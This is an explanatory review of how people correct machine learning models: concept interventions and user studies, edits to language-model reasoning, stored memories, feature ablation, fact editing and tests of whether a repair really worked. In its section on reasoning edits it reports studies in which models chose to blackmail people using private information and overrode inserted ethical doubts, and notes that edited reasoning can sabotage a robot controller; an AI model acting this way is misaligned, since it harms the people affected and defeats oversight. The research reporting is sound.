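In one restaurant review, the customer praised the food and service but wanted quieter music. The model predicted five stars instead of four because it gave too much weight to "Customer Expectations", a concept that wasn't in the review. The trees included it among the three concepts to check, and a single intervention fixed the rating. On a small set of misclassified news articles and reviews, which three PhD students had labelled by hand, the trees needed fewer interventions than the other methods. Choosing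 concepts by their weights in a linear model did worse than choosing at random.

Having a person check more concepts doesn't always save more work. Skirzyński and colleagues had models check Sudoku boards, with one concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks. The models had to be right on 99% of the boards they decided and could pass the rest to a person. The researchers measured the work saved as the share of boards a model decided minus the share of concepts a person had to check. For one design, this saving rose from 53% to 67% when the person checked up to three concepts on each deferred board. It fell to 58% when the person checked all 27, although the margins of error were wide.

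### What simulated corrections assume

Papers on concept models usually report large gains from interventions, but software makes the corrections. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), for example, reports gains of 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points from "human intervention" on the classes its models confused most, although no person intervened. Software looked up each image's correct class and added that class's most important concept to the model's description, which gave the model a strong hint at the answer.

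The robot experiment shows how much the results depend on where the corrections come from. Skirzyński and colleagues compared corrections from the true values, from a simulated expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time, and from a language model that was given the pictures.

| Source of corrections | None | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 concepts | All uncertain concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
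| True values | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

The expert helped most when correcting only one concept, probably because further corrections replaced too many right values with wrong ones. The language model was also right about 80% of the concepts overall, but it was no better than chance at detecting knees, which needed correcting most often. When the researchers swapped the expert's and the language model's answers about knees, the gains from their corrections swapped too.

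### Clinicians and card players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested interventions with twelve clinicians who had expertise in dermatology. Each clinician diagnosed ten photographs of skin as either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A model gave a second opinion based on 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". Clinicians could change each concept's value with a slider from 0 to 1, which updated the model's answer. The model was 88.5% accurate on its test set but only 70% accurate on the ten photographs.

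Seven of the clinicians made 93 interventions between them. Nearly half were small or repeated adjustments, which suggests that people were exploring how the model worked. Only 14 of the 93 changed the model's answer. The corrected concepts were generally at least as accurate as the original ones, but the model's diagnoses mostly weren't. The clinicians who intervened were right 78.6% of the time and the others 78.0%, which is no real difference.

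When clinicians didn't intervene, they gave the same diagnosis as the model 82% of the time. When they did, they agreed with its first answer 66% of the time, which is closer to its true accuracy of 70%. Furby and colleagues conclude that interventions helped people calibrate their trust. This is possible, but agreement is only an indirect measure of trust. Clinicians may also have used the sliders mainly when they already doubted the model, in which case the doubt would have caused the interventions rather than resulted from them.

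In the second experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with advice from a model that took pictures of the cards as input. Its concepts included the player's total and the dealer's first card. One version chose the best move 98.9% of the time. The other, trained on cards with a different design for aces and sevens, was 81.3% accurate. Half of the players could change the concepts, and 23 of those 52 did, making 243 interventions.

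Players agreed with the model's first answer on about 77% of moves, whether or not they intervened. When they intervened, agreement was 87% if answers the model gave after an intervention also counted. Players who intervened therefore had more answers to agree with, and they could move the sliders until the model recommended what they already wanted to do.

The average share of best moves in the groups without heat maps was:

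| What players could do | More accurate model | Less accurate model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| See only the model's move | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Also see the concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Also change the concepts, but never did | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Also change the concepts, and did | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Showing people the concepts significantly improved their play. Interventions seemed to help with the less accurate model, but overall, players who intervened did not do significantly better than those who could have but didn't (p = 0.195). With the more accurate model, there was little to correct, and most interventions were exploratory. They tended to make its advice worse, and some players probably then agreed with the worse answer. Each group began with only 13 people, and players chose whether to intervene, so none of these differences is reliable on its own.

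Furby and colleagues describe an earlier study in which interventions by real people were more successful. Users could edit the concepts used by a document recommender, and their edits improved the accuracy of its recommendations by 20–47%. People are the best authority on what they want to read, but they can easily misjudge a skin lesion.

### A larger test

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two much larger experiments. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people tried to tell apart two species of sparrow. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right on eight of them. The model used only six concepts, which people could switch on or off, and the researchers had checked that the sparrow concepts were visible in every photograph.

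| Help from the model | Emails judged correctly | Sparrows judged correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Letting people change the concepts had almost no effect beyond that of showing them the concepts. About a third of the people who had this option never used it. Those who did mostly used it sensibly. In the sparrow experiment, people changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones.

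People judged 88% of the sparrows correctly when they had changed at least one concept, and 79% when they hadn't. When people who never changed a concept were left out, the group that could do so scored 86%, significantly more than the group that saw only the model's answer. Part of this difference may be because more motivated people were more likely to use the controls. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains all of it, because leaving out the same kind of participant made no difference in the email experiment. But motivated people may have had less to gain in that experiment. It is easy to check whether a sparrow has a striped chest, while email concepts such as "time pressure" are a matter of interpretation. Changing the email concepts didn't improve people's judgements (82% correct with changes and 83% without).

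## Correcting language models through their reasoning and internal features

A concept bottleneck model lets people correct only the concepts on its list. Many language models reason in writing before they answer, and people can correct anything in that text. An edit normally affects only that answer, so to make the correction last, someone has to store it for later questions or change the model itself.

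### Editing a reasoning trace

A language model computes each token from all the text before it, including its own reasoning. Suppose a model is checking an insurance claim and writes:

1. The policy covers this kind of damage.
2. The invoice is dated three weeks after the repair.
3. An invoice written that late is probably forged.
4. The claim is probably fraudulent.

The clerk knows that this garage sends all its invoices at the end of the month, so she replaces step 3 with that fact. The software deletes step 4 and has the model continue from the corrected text. The edit can change the answer even if the original trace was unfaithful, because the edited text is part of the model's input.

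Editing a model's written reasoning can strongly affect what it does. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tested a model that controls a robot and writes out its reasoning before it acts. When the instruction named the wrong thing, inserting correct reasoning recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate. Inserting wrong reasoning after a correct instruction lowered the success rate by 20.8 points, so anyone able to correct such a model this way could also sabotage it.

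Real traces are often too long to check comfortably. Pang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Reasoning*, built a prototype called Hippo that turns the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 into an editable tree:

1. GPT-4o splits the reasoning into topics and subtopics, each in its own box.
2. GPT-4o also flags boxes that depend on the user's preferences or circumstances, such as their budget. Hippo pauses at these and asks for input.
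3. The user answers or skips the question, and can edit, add, delete or regenerate any box.
4. DeepSeek-R1 writes its answer from the edited reasoning.

Sixteen people worked through two everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take over the finances of ageing parents. They used Hippo for one and a version that showed the reasoning as ordinary editable text for the other. With Hippo, everyone answered the questions displayed and added or regenerated some content, but people rarely edited a box unless a question had prompted them. With ordinary text, only four people typed in their own experiences or opinions. One participant knew that editing was possible but said, "I don't know where to start."

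People felt more in control with Hippo (5.75 against 4.19 on a seven-point scale) and more aware of the model's assumptions (6.25 against 4.69). They were also more confident in their decisions (6.06 against 5.06), but not significantly more satisfied with the answers. The dilemmas had no right answer, so the study can't show whether the extra confidence was justified.

### Schröppel's experiment

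Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested reasoning that users can correct on maths problems, which have clearly right or wrong answers. In his system, a model writes its reasoning as self-contained steps, each with a goal, premises and a result. Clicking on part of a step highlights the earlier parts it depends on. A user who finds a mistake writes feedback at that step, and the model keeps the earlier steps and rewrites the rest.

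Llama 3.3 70B was about as accurate in this format (95.9%) as with ordinary step-by-step reasoning (95.3%). But its responses were about three times as long, because each step had to repeat the context it needed.

In the experiment, each participant checked four of the model's answers, two right and two wrong. When participants judged an answer wrong, they explained the mistake and the model tried again. Schröppel recruited 122 people and excluded those who failed attention checks or repeatedly copied text from the page, leaving 80. Of these, 37 saw the structured steps and 43 saw ordinary reasoning.

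| Measure | Structured steps | Ordinary reasoning | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usefulness (1–7) | 5.83 | 5.43 | Yes |
| Ease of use (1–7) | 6.09 | 5.69 | Yes |
| Trust (1–7) | 6.13 | 6.03 | No |
| Answers judged correctly | 62% | 68% | No |
| Wrong answers repaired by feedback | 36% | 60% | No |

People preferred the structured steps, but there is no sign that the steps helped them find or repair mistakes. The repair figures cover only participants who recognised at least one wrong answer. That was 13 people (35%) with structured steps and 24 (56%) with ordinary reasoning. This difference could also be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think that the structure made errors easier to see. Schröppel suggests that the extra length of the structured steps may have cancelled out their benefits.

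The trust ratings are worrying too. Both groups rated their trust in the system above 6 out of 7 after checking its answers, even though half of those answers were wrong. Of the 80 participants, 43 had missed both wrong answers.

### Editing a step or replying to it

A user who can't edit a model's reasoning directly can still reply that, for example, step 3 is wrong. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Interaction*, compared such replies with direct edits on 20,000 difficult science and maths questions. The model initially answered 54% correctly. After one round of correction, this rose to 65% with replies and 75% with edits, so replies repaired about 24% of the initial failures and edits about 45%. After four rounds, accuracy was 80% with replies and 87% with edits.

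The method also processes the text after a person edits it, because in early tests models often repeated their old mistakes when the new input was so similar to the original. The software highlights the edited passage, hides numbers in the surrounding text and removes most of what came after the edit. A second language model then condenses the result into a new prompt. The correction rate fell by 23% without the highlighting, hiding and removal, and by 18% without the condensing. Much of the advantage over replies may therefore come from this processing.

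Software that had the reference solutions also made most of the corrections. On 200 problems that the model had initially failed, students fixed 172 within four rounds, compared with 150 for the software. But the students came from leading universities, and Zhou and colleagues accept that the method suits people who know the subject. The model may follow a user's incorrect correction and produce a justification for the error.

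Language models often fail to correct their mistakes even when a reply gives them excellent feedback. In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), models had up to ten attempts at each problem. After each failure, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the right answer, explained what had gone wrong without revealing the answer. On a hard maths competition, even the best models remained 15–25% below the accuracy they could have reached by using all the feedback. The models tested included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, and newer ones may respond better.

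One cause may be that the mistake stays in the conversation. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined small models that operate software tools. After a command failed, the models repeated it exactly on 19% of items, although none would have written it before the first attempt. Most of the effect came from the failed command being in the transcript, whatever the error message said. For these models, deleting a wrong step should work better than leaving it in and commenting on it.

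Replacing a step in a model's reasoning may not change its decision. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied fictional scenarios in which models could use private information for blackmail. The researchers edited the models' reasoning by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to stop. Handwritten sentences had little effect on the final decision, and the models often ignored or soon overrode them. When the researchers removed a sentence about the model's plan, the same idea tended to reappear later.

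Sentences the model could have written itself worked better. They had the model produce many continuations from the same point, then picked one with the intended meaning. For some kinds of sentence, this eliminated blackmail. An interface could use the same method by offering the user several versions of a step instead of an empty text box.

These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Zhou and colleagues. Correcting a number or rule in a maths problem changes what follows from it, but a model can mention an ethical concern and still make the same decision.

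Many users can't edit the model's real reasoning trace. Conklin and North (2026) report in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* that OpenAI provides summaries and keeps the full reasoning encrypted, while Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3 return the text. DeepSeek's service ignores reasoning from earlier turns unless the request includes tools. Editing the text on the screen may therefore not change the model's input.

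In a long conversation, the model may also have repeated a mistake in later answers and summaries. Conklin and North propose an interface that marks these repetitions for review and starts a new branch of the conversation from the corrected version. So far, their prototype only displays the reasoning and lets people navigate it.

### Storing corrections in words

A system can save the clerk's explanation of the garage's billing habits and add it to the model's input when a similar claim comes up, so she doesn't have to repeat it each time.

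*Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) presents an early example, TeachMe, which answers science questions. It supports each answer with a short "proof", a few statements from which the answer follows. In one conversation, a user asked whether a magnet can attract a penny. TeachMe answered yes, because pennies are made of magnetic metal. The user replied that pennies are made of copper. TeachMe still answered yes, but its new proof included the statement that magnets attract copper. The user marked this as false, and TeachMe changed its answer.

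TeachMe saved both of the user's facts as sentences. For each new question, it does the following:

1. A search program finds up to five saved sentences that share words with the question.
2. The software adds them to the model's input.
3. The model writes a proof for each possible answer, and also tries to build proofs that start with each of the saved sentences.
4. The software rejects any proof containing a statement that the model itself labels false, and chooses the answer with the highest-scoring proof.

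When the user asked about a copper pan, the search found the sentence about magnets and copper, and TeachMe answered correctly without any change to the model.

Eight people from the researchers' organisation each corrected TeachMe on five questions, which took about 19 minutes. Its accuracy on 26 other questions rose from 38% to 55%. Across all eight users, 41 answers changed from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong. The gain would probably be smaller on a random set of questions, because the researchers chose questions that were difficult for TeachMe, and the 26 test questions relied on the same five facts as the questions used for correction.

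A true correction can cause a new error. TeachMe had correctly answered that salmon use gills to breathe in water. After a user taught it that animals can navigate by magnetic patterns, its search retrieved this irrelevant fact for the gills question, which changed the scores enough for TeachMe to choose penguins instead. In a larger test with simulated users, missing a relevant fact was more common than retrieving an irrelevant one. Of the 50 remaining errors that the researchers examined, 27 involved a relevant saved fact that the search had missed.

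Later systems store more than single facts. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026), a language model turns criticism of its work into general guidelines, saves them in files and opens the files when it needs them. *ReasonEdit* (2026) stores people's reasoning to correct a model that answers questions about images. It assumes the reasoning is accurate, and searching the stored reasoning takes longer as more is added. *MemoryBench* (2025), which used simulated users, found that existing memory systems were far from using feedback effectively.

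### Memory in current assistants

ChatGPT now gives ordinary users a version of this. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced a memory for ChatGPT that updates itself in the background from past conversations. According to The Decoder, users can read a summary of what it has stored and select "Make a correction" or "Don't mention this again" beside an entry. The previous system relied on users to keep its memories current, and the memories could contradict one another. According to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*, the memory's score for staying accurate over time rose from 52% to 75% in OpenAI's internal tests.

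These memories often work differently from TeachMe's. *PersistBench* (2026) notes that assistants usually add a fixed set of memories at the start of every conversation, instead of searching for ones relevant to the question. A correction is then always present, but so are irrelevant memories. It can also be hard to find the memory that caused a problem. ChatGPT lists sources for personalised responses, but OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete.

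Automatic summaries can lose the details that make a correction valid. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, had stored after conversations. Hermes kept the old value in 27–47% of cases where a user had revised something. When a proposal applied only in certain circumstances, OpenJarvis kept that restriction 4–11% of the time. Such an agent might save the clerk's explanation as "late invoices are fine" and omit the garage's name.

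Memory can also preserve a user's mistakes. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which users expressed plausible misconceptions about science, medicine and ethics. Models with memory systems agreed with the misconceptions more often than models that had the whole conversation in their input, with rates up to 40% higher. The memory systems tended to store what the user had said without the context that corrected it.

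Once a false claim is in an agent's notes, users should edit the notes rather than take the claim back in conversation. Editing worked better when *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) compared the two. Two rounds of editing cut later failures from 35.3% to 29.9% in one agent and from 36.5% to 30.9% in another. Both rates were slightly lower than without stored notes, even though about three-quarters of the false claims remained. The edits may have made the agents more cautious about the remaining claims. A single strong instruction at the time of saving worked as well as the two rounds of editing.

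### Changing the model itself

A stored correction works only if the software retrieves it and the model uses it. Training can make the change permanent. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) turns edits to reasoning traces into training data. Suppose the instruction is to reason in Chinese and the model starts in English. An editor replaces the first English words, the model continues, and the editor edits again at the next violation. Training then makes the model more likely to write the replacements itself, while a penalty keeps the text between edits close to what the original model would write. The editor is a script or another language model, but a person's edits could be used the same way.

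Some faults never appear in the trace, so nobody can correct them there. Another approach is to change the model's internal features. Someone reads the labels of the components that a sparse autoencoder finds in the model's activity. If a component has nothing to do with the task, the software removes its contribution:

h′ = h − a × d

Here h is the list of numbers inside the model at one point in the text, d is the pattern of numbers that represents the feature, and a is how active the feature is.

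*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), by Marks, Rager and colleagues, introduced SHIFT, a method for correcting a classifier by switching off internal features that people judge irrelevant to its task. The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. The classifier mostly learned to detect gender, and its accuracy on balanced data was only 62%. The researchers found 67 features that influenced its answers, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession and switched those off. Accuracy rose to about 88%, and to 93% after they retrained the classifier without those features.

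This is the same kind of correction as marking a word or image patch as irrelevant, but it also works for a property such as gender that is spread over many words. It didn't require biographies of female professors or male nurses. However, the language model was very small, and experts interpreted the features.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, from 2025, removes unwanted features during training so that the model learns the task without relying on them. In models that start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions after learning to write insecure code, it reduced those answers about tenfold without changing the training data. Monitor, an interface that the research organisation Transluce released in 2024, lets users switch off groups of neurons while they chat with a model. In its best-known example, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly ranks 9.11 above 9.8, and the active neurons include some associated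 with Bible verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:8. Switching off these neurons can correct the answer.

### Steering by editing a description

Another way to make such changes is to edit the descriptions that natural language autoencoders produce, as in the example of the rhyming couplet. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, used such edits to change how a model reasons throughout its answer. The aim was to stop a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, from checking its work unnecessarily:

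1. Take a maths solution by the model and find the 35 places where it is about to express doubt, usually with a word like "Wait" or "But".
2. Generate an English description of the model's activity at each place. The last paragraph of each description predicts what the model will write next.
3. Replace that paragraph with a prediction that the model will carry on with the solution.
4. Convert the original and edited descriptions back into numbers, and average the differences. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction called N.
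5. When the model solves a new problem, add N at paragraph breaks in its reasoning.

The last step changes the model's activity from h to

h′ = h + α × ‖h‖ × N

where ‖h‖ is the length of h and α sets the strength. Vitenko used α = 1 for this model, so the added numbers were as large as the activity itself.

On a standard set of school maths problems, the model wrote 46% less and its accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points. On harder problems from the MATH-500 set, it wrote 31% less and lost 3 points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points for every model size tested. At full strength, the small model switched to Chinese in 37% of its attempts at hard problems.

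The edit removed useful checks along with useless ones. Some of the doubt in the solution used to build N was justified, because the model had calculated an area of 624 when the problem gave it as 288. Vitenko trained a program that could often predict when a useful check was coming, but neither of two attempts to make the steering selective improved the results. Someone who reads "stop doubting the answer" in an edited description might expect a narrower effect.

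VERS also replaced every final paragraph with the same text, and Vitenko didn't test whether the rest of the description was necessary. The results show that edited descriptions can produce a strong intervention, but not that people can use them to make precise repairs.

### Editing a stored fact

Sometimes the fault is a single outdated fact. Suppose an insurer has moved its head office from Lyon to Milan. Methods such as ROME (short for Rank-One Model Editing) change the weights of the model so that it gives the new answer. They treat one layer of the network as a lookup table, in which a table of weights W turns a list of numbers for the insurer, k, into a list of numbers about it, Wk. The method first finds a new list, v, that makes the model answer "Milan". In simplified form, the smallest change to the weights that produces v is

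W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ ÷ (kᵀk)

With these weights, the insurer's numbers k now give exactly v. For any other subject, with numbers q, the output changes by

(v − Wk) × (kᵀq ÷ kᵀk)

The fraction measures how much q overlaps with k. If another insurer has similar numbers, the edit may also partly change where the model places that insurer's head office. The real method reduces this side effect by accounting for which numbers are common in ordinary text.

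The formula also shows why an edit can fail to reach related facts. The question "Which insurers are based in Milan?" starts from the numbers for Milan, which may overlap little with those for the insurer, so the answer may not change. The model may also still answer "France" to a question about which country the insurer's head office is in, because the method chose v to produce the word "Milan".

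Zhong and colleagues introduced the MQuAKE question set in 2023 to test whether an edited model can draw conclusions that depend on the edited fact. Models edited with the methods then available recalled the edited facts well but failed badly on the conclusions. The same year, Cohen and colleagues found that models answered related questions better when the new fact was stated in the prompt than when it was added with the editing methods they tested.

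Newer methods combine editing with reasoning. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) introduces CoT2Edit, which trains a model to reason in writing about edited facts. CoT2Edit did better than weight-editing methods in nearly all tests on three models, including tests with questions that take several steps to answer. It could also handle facts written in ordinary prose, which the weight-editing methods couldn't.

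Dalvi Mishra and colleagues left TeachMe's model unchanged partly because early editing methods could cause uncontrollable changes elsewhere. A fact stored as a sentence is also much easier to find and remove when it goes out of date.

### Choosing where to make a correction

| Correction | Who can make it | What it reaches | What it can disturb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edited reasoning trace | Users, if the provider lets them edit the real trace | One answer | Later steps of that answer |
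| Stored correction | Most users | Later questions, if the system retrieves and uses it | Unrelated answers, when the system applies it too widely |
| Feature switched off | People with access to the model's internals | Every output that uses the feature | Useful behaviour that relies on the same feature |
| Edited fact | People who can change the model's weights | Mostly questions close to the edited one | Facts about similar subjects |

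The clerk's explanation of the garage's invoices belongs in the stored notes, labeled with the garage's name, because it applies to many claims. She can delete it if the garage changes how it writes them. Editing the trace is enough for a mistake that is unlikely to happen again, such as a misread date.

Changing the model makes more sense for a fault like the use of gender in the biographies. The fault affected thousands of cases, and a written reminder to ignore gender might not have stopped the classifier from using it. But changing the model affects every user, even in cases where the feature was useful. Editing a single fact in the weights is harder to justify when the same fact could go in the prompt. Anyone can see it there, and current evidence suggests that the model applies it better to related questions.

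## Checking that a correction changed the model

Many correction methods train a model to give a better explanation. The explanation can then improve while the model keeps making the same mistakes, and someone who checks only the explanation will conclude that the correction worked.

Here is an invented example. An insurer has a classifier that decides from photographs whether hail or a collision damaged a car. One photographer took most of the hail pictures in the training data and another took most of the collision pictures, and each put a name tag in the corner. The classifier is right on 95% of ordinary photographs. When engineers swap the tags between the two classes, it is right on only 60%. The clerk sees the tag highlighted in a heat map and marks it as irrelevant, and the engineers retrain the model. They might get either of two results:

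| Invented figures | Before | Only the explanation improves | The model improves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tag highlighted in the heat map | Yes | No | No |
| Right on ordinary photographs | 95% | 94% | 91% |
| Right with the tags swapped | 60% | 62% | 89% |

The heat map looks the same in both cases. Accuracy on ordinary photographs is also misleading, because a real repair can lower it by removing a useful clue. Only the photographs with swapped tags show whether the fault remains.

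A penalty on the explanation can fail to correct the model. Let t be 1 for the hail photographer's tag and −1 for the other, and suppose the tag adds 3 × tanh(5t) to the hail score. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off near 1 and −1, so one tag adds almost exactly 3, the other subtracts as much, and swapping them moves the score by about 6. But the slope at t = 1 is only about 0.0027. The penalty from Ross and colleagues squares the slope, so even at a strength of 1,000 it adds only about 0.007 to the loss, which puts almost no pressure on the model to stop using the tag.

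### Better explanations, similar behaviour

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, measured how often better explanations come with better behaviour. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added a spurious clue about the type of clothing: a coloured square in the corner, a particular kind of background or a tint over the whole image. The clue matched the clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images and was random in the main test.

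One of their methods penalised heat maps that highlighted areas outside the clothing, and another rewarded heat maps that matched its outline. These two methods raised the share of highlighting that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Another method also trained the model on copies of each picture that showed only the clothing. It improved the heat maps less but raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The copies leave out the clue, so the model has to learn to do without it. This worked best for the squares and the strongly matched backgrounds, and less well for the tint, which also covers the clothing.

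In one case, a partial repair made the remaining fault harder to see. The square had matched the clothing in 95% of the training images, and the researchers combined the heat-map methods with those that changed the training data. Accuracy with random squares rose, and the heat maps, which had originally pointed to the square, shifted towards the clothing. But when the researchers deleted pixels in order of their supposed importance, they found the explanations less faithful than before. Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that the heat maps had shifted towards the clothing more than the model had.

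The penalties may have been too weak in some of these tests. Ross and colleagues recommend a penalty about as large as the ordinary loss, but here it was sometimes a hundred times smaller, mainly in one of the two kinds of network. However, Dembinsky and colleagues found that even small penalties changed the heat maps, and that stronger ones added little. They also chose each method's penalty strength by its accuracy on images with random clues, which probably slightly inflates all the accuracy gains.

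Goodhart's law says that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Training a language model on how its reasoning looks carries the same risk.

*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) found a similar gap in medical images. The researchers trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays taken from the front or from the back. In the training data, 90% of the sick patients had X-rays of one type, and the test data reversed this pattern. The researchers also measured how well the heat maps matched boxes marking the diseased areas. Their overlap score divides the area that the heat map and the boxes share by the total area they cover.

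| Training | AUROC (0.5 is guessing) | Overlap with the boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels only | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Penalty from Ross and colleagues | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask, a similar penalty | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Everything outside the boxes scrambled | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Internal features kept similar with and without scrambling | 0.68 | 0.08 |

The network with the best heat maps did no better than guessing, while the most accurate network had worse heat maps than the uncorrected one. Better heat maps had gone with better accuracy on simple artificial images, so success on such images may not carry over to real ones. Viviano and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to detect a pattern inside the boxes and then respond to similar patterns outside them. Their data sets were small and the reversal was extreme, so heat maps and accuracy may be more closely related in milder cases.

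Correcting explanations can still be useful if the explanations are reliable. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) penalises a marked feature's importance across a region around each training example, not only at the example itself. This makes it harder for a model to avoid the penalty through a flat spot like the one in the tanh curve. Accuracy was 6 points higher on average than with earlier methods.

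### How to check a repair

The most direct test is to change only the suspected feature. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) add the feature to inputs that lack it and that the model doesn't assign to the class associated with it. The score is the fraction of answers that switch to that class. For example, if the insurer's engineers add the hail photographer's tag to 500 untagged pictures that the model classifies as collisions, and 200 of the answers change to hail, the score is 0.4. Adebayo and colleagues treated a model as relying on the feature if its score was above 0.85, and as not relying on it if the score was below 0.1.

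Dembinsky and colleagues also show the model the object and the clue separately, and subtract one accuracy from the other:

preference for the object = accuracy on the object alone − accuracy on the clue alone

The engineers could test the model on the car against a plain background and on the tag in an otherwise empty image. If the correction worked, the model should do well on the car and score close to chance on the tag. The engineers should check both accuracies, because the difference between them can also grow when the model gets worse at recognising the car but loses even more accuracy on the tag.

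These tests show whether the model still uses the tag, but not whether it now relies on good evidence. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes this criticism of the usual test, which uses data without the known shortcut. The insurer's model might now rely on the floor of the hail photographer's studio instead of the tag. The engineers therefore also need to test it on pictures unlike the ones the clerk corrected, such as photographs customers took on the street.

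People checking a correction should also recheck the cases the model got right before. Average accuracy can stay the same while the correction fixes 30 answers and breaks 30 others, so it helps to compare the answers one by one. Some losses are acceptable, such as the lower accuracy that Dembinsky and colleagues often found on images where the clue was still informative.

A different explanation method provides another check. Dembinsky and colleagues trained on simple gradient-based heat maps. Explanations from two related methods improved similarly, but those from LIME, SHAP and a method that covers parts of the image improved less, and less consistently. If the tag has disappeared from the heat map but LIME still ranks it highly, the repair needs a closer look. This is weaker evidence than testing the model on a changed input, because heat maps can also highlight a tag the model doesn't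 rely on, as they often did in experiments by Adebayo and colleagues.

### Fixing one shortcut can expose another

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on others. They showed this with pictures of cars and with ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) gives a simple explanation that doesn't require the model to give the other shortcut more weight. Suppose a model identifies birds by adding up points. The bird's shape counts for 3, the background for 2 and a watermark for 4, and a clue that suggests the wrong answer counts as negative.

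| Misleading clues | Before correction | After the background is removed from the sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watermark | 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 (right) | 3 − 4 = −1 (wrong) |
| Watermark and background | 3 − 2 − 4 = −3 (wrong) | 3 − 4 = −1 (wrong) |

The watermark still counts for 4, but the background no longer helps offset it. The worst case has improved from −3 to −1, but not enough to change the answer. Alavi proved that, in a simplified model of this kind, correcting more shortcuts never lowers accuracy in the worst group of cases but can lower it in other groups.

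Alavi found the same pattern with photographs of birds. A network trained without corrections was right 66.5% of the time in its worst group. Training on copies of the photographs with different backgrounds raised accuracy in the worst group to 93.4%, but lowered it from 97.3% to 93.5% on photographs where only the watermark was misleading. When the copies changed the watermark instead, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 86.2% on photographs where only the background was misleading. Correcting both raised accuracy in the worst group to 98.2%. He therefore recommends reporting results for every combination of misleading clues.

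A test can also miss shortcuts when a model uses several at once. In one experiment, Alavi added eight artificial clues to images of cats and dogs. Changing one clue rarely changed the model's answer because the others outweighed it, and a test that counted changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs. Measuring how much the model's score changed revealed all eight. The engineers who swap the photographers' tags should therefore check the scores as well as the answers.

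### Faults that people don't notice

People have to suspect a feature before they can test it, and explanations are supposed to help them notice suspicious ones. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations do this in a study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, usually with one of three kinds of explanation, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use. Some classifiers relied on a spurious feature. The researchers warned only one of the two groups of participants about possible spurious features.

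| Median rating | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people who didn't know what to look for. This is slightly too harsh, since explanations lowered the flawed model's rating from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a model with that rating might well go into use. The only people who clearly rejected it had been warned and shown the importance of named concepts. Some features were hard to detect even for researchers who knew about them. The explanation methods could pick out a visible tag but were poor at picking out a blurred background.

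*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion, arguing that some kinds of explanation may reveal unknown spurious features. Teso and colleagues also argue that standard tests easily miss such features if nobody looks at explanations. Both positions are compatible with using explanations to find suspected spurious features, then changing inputs to test whether the model relies on them.

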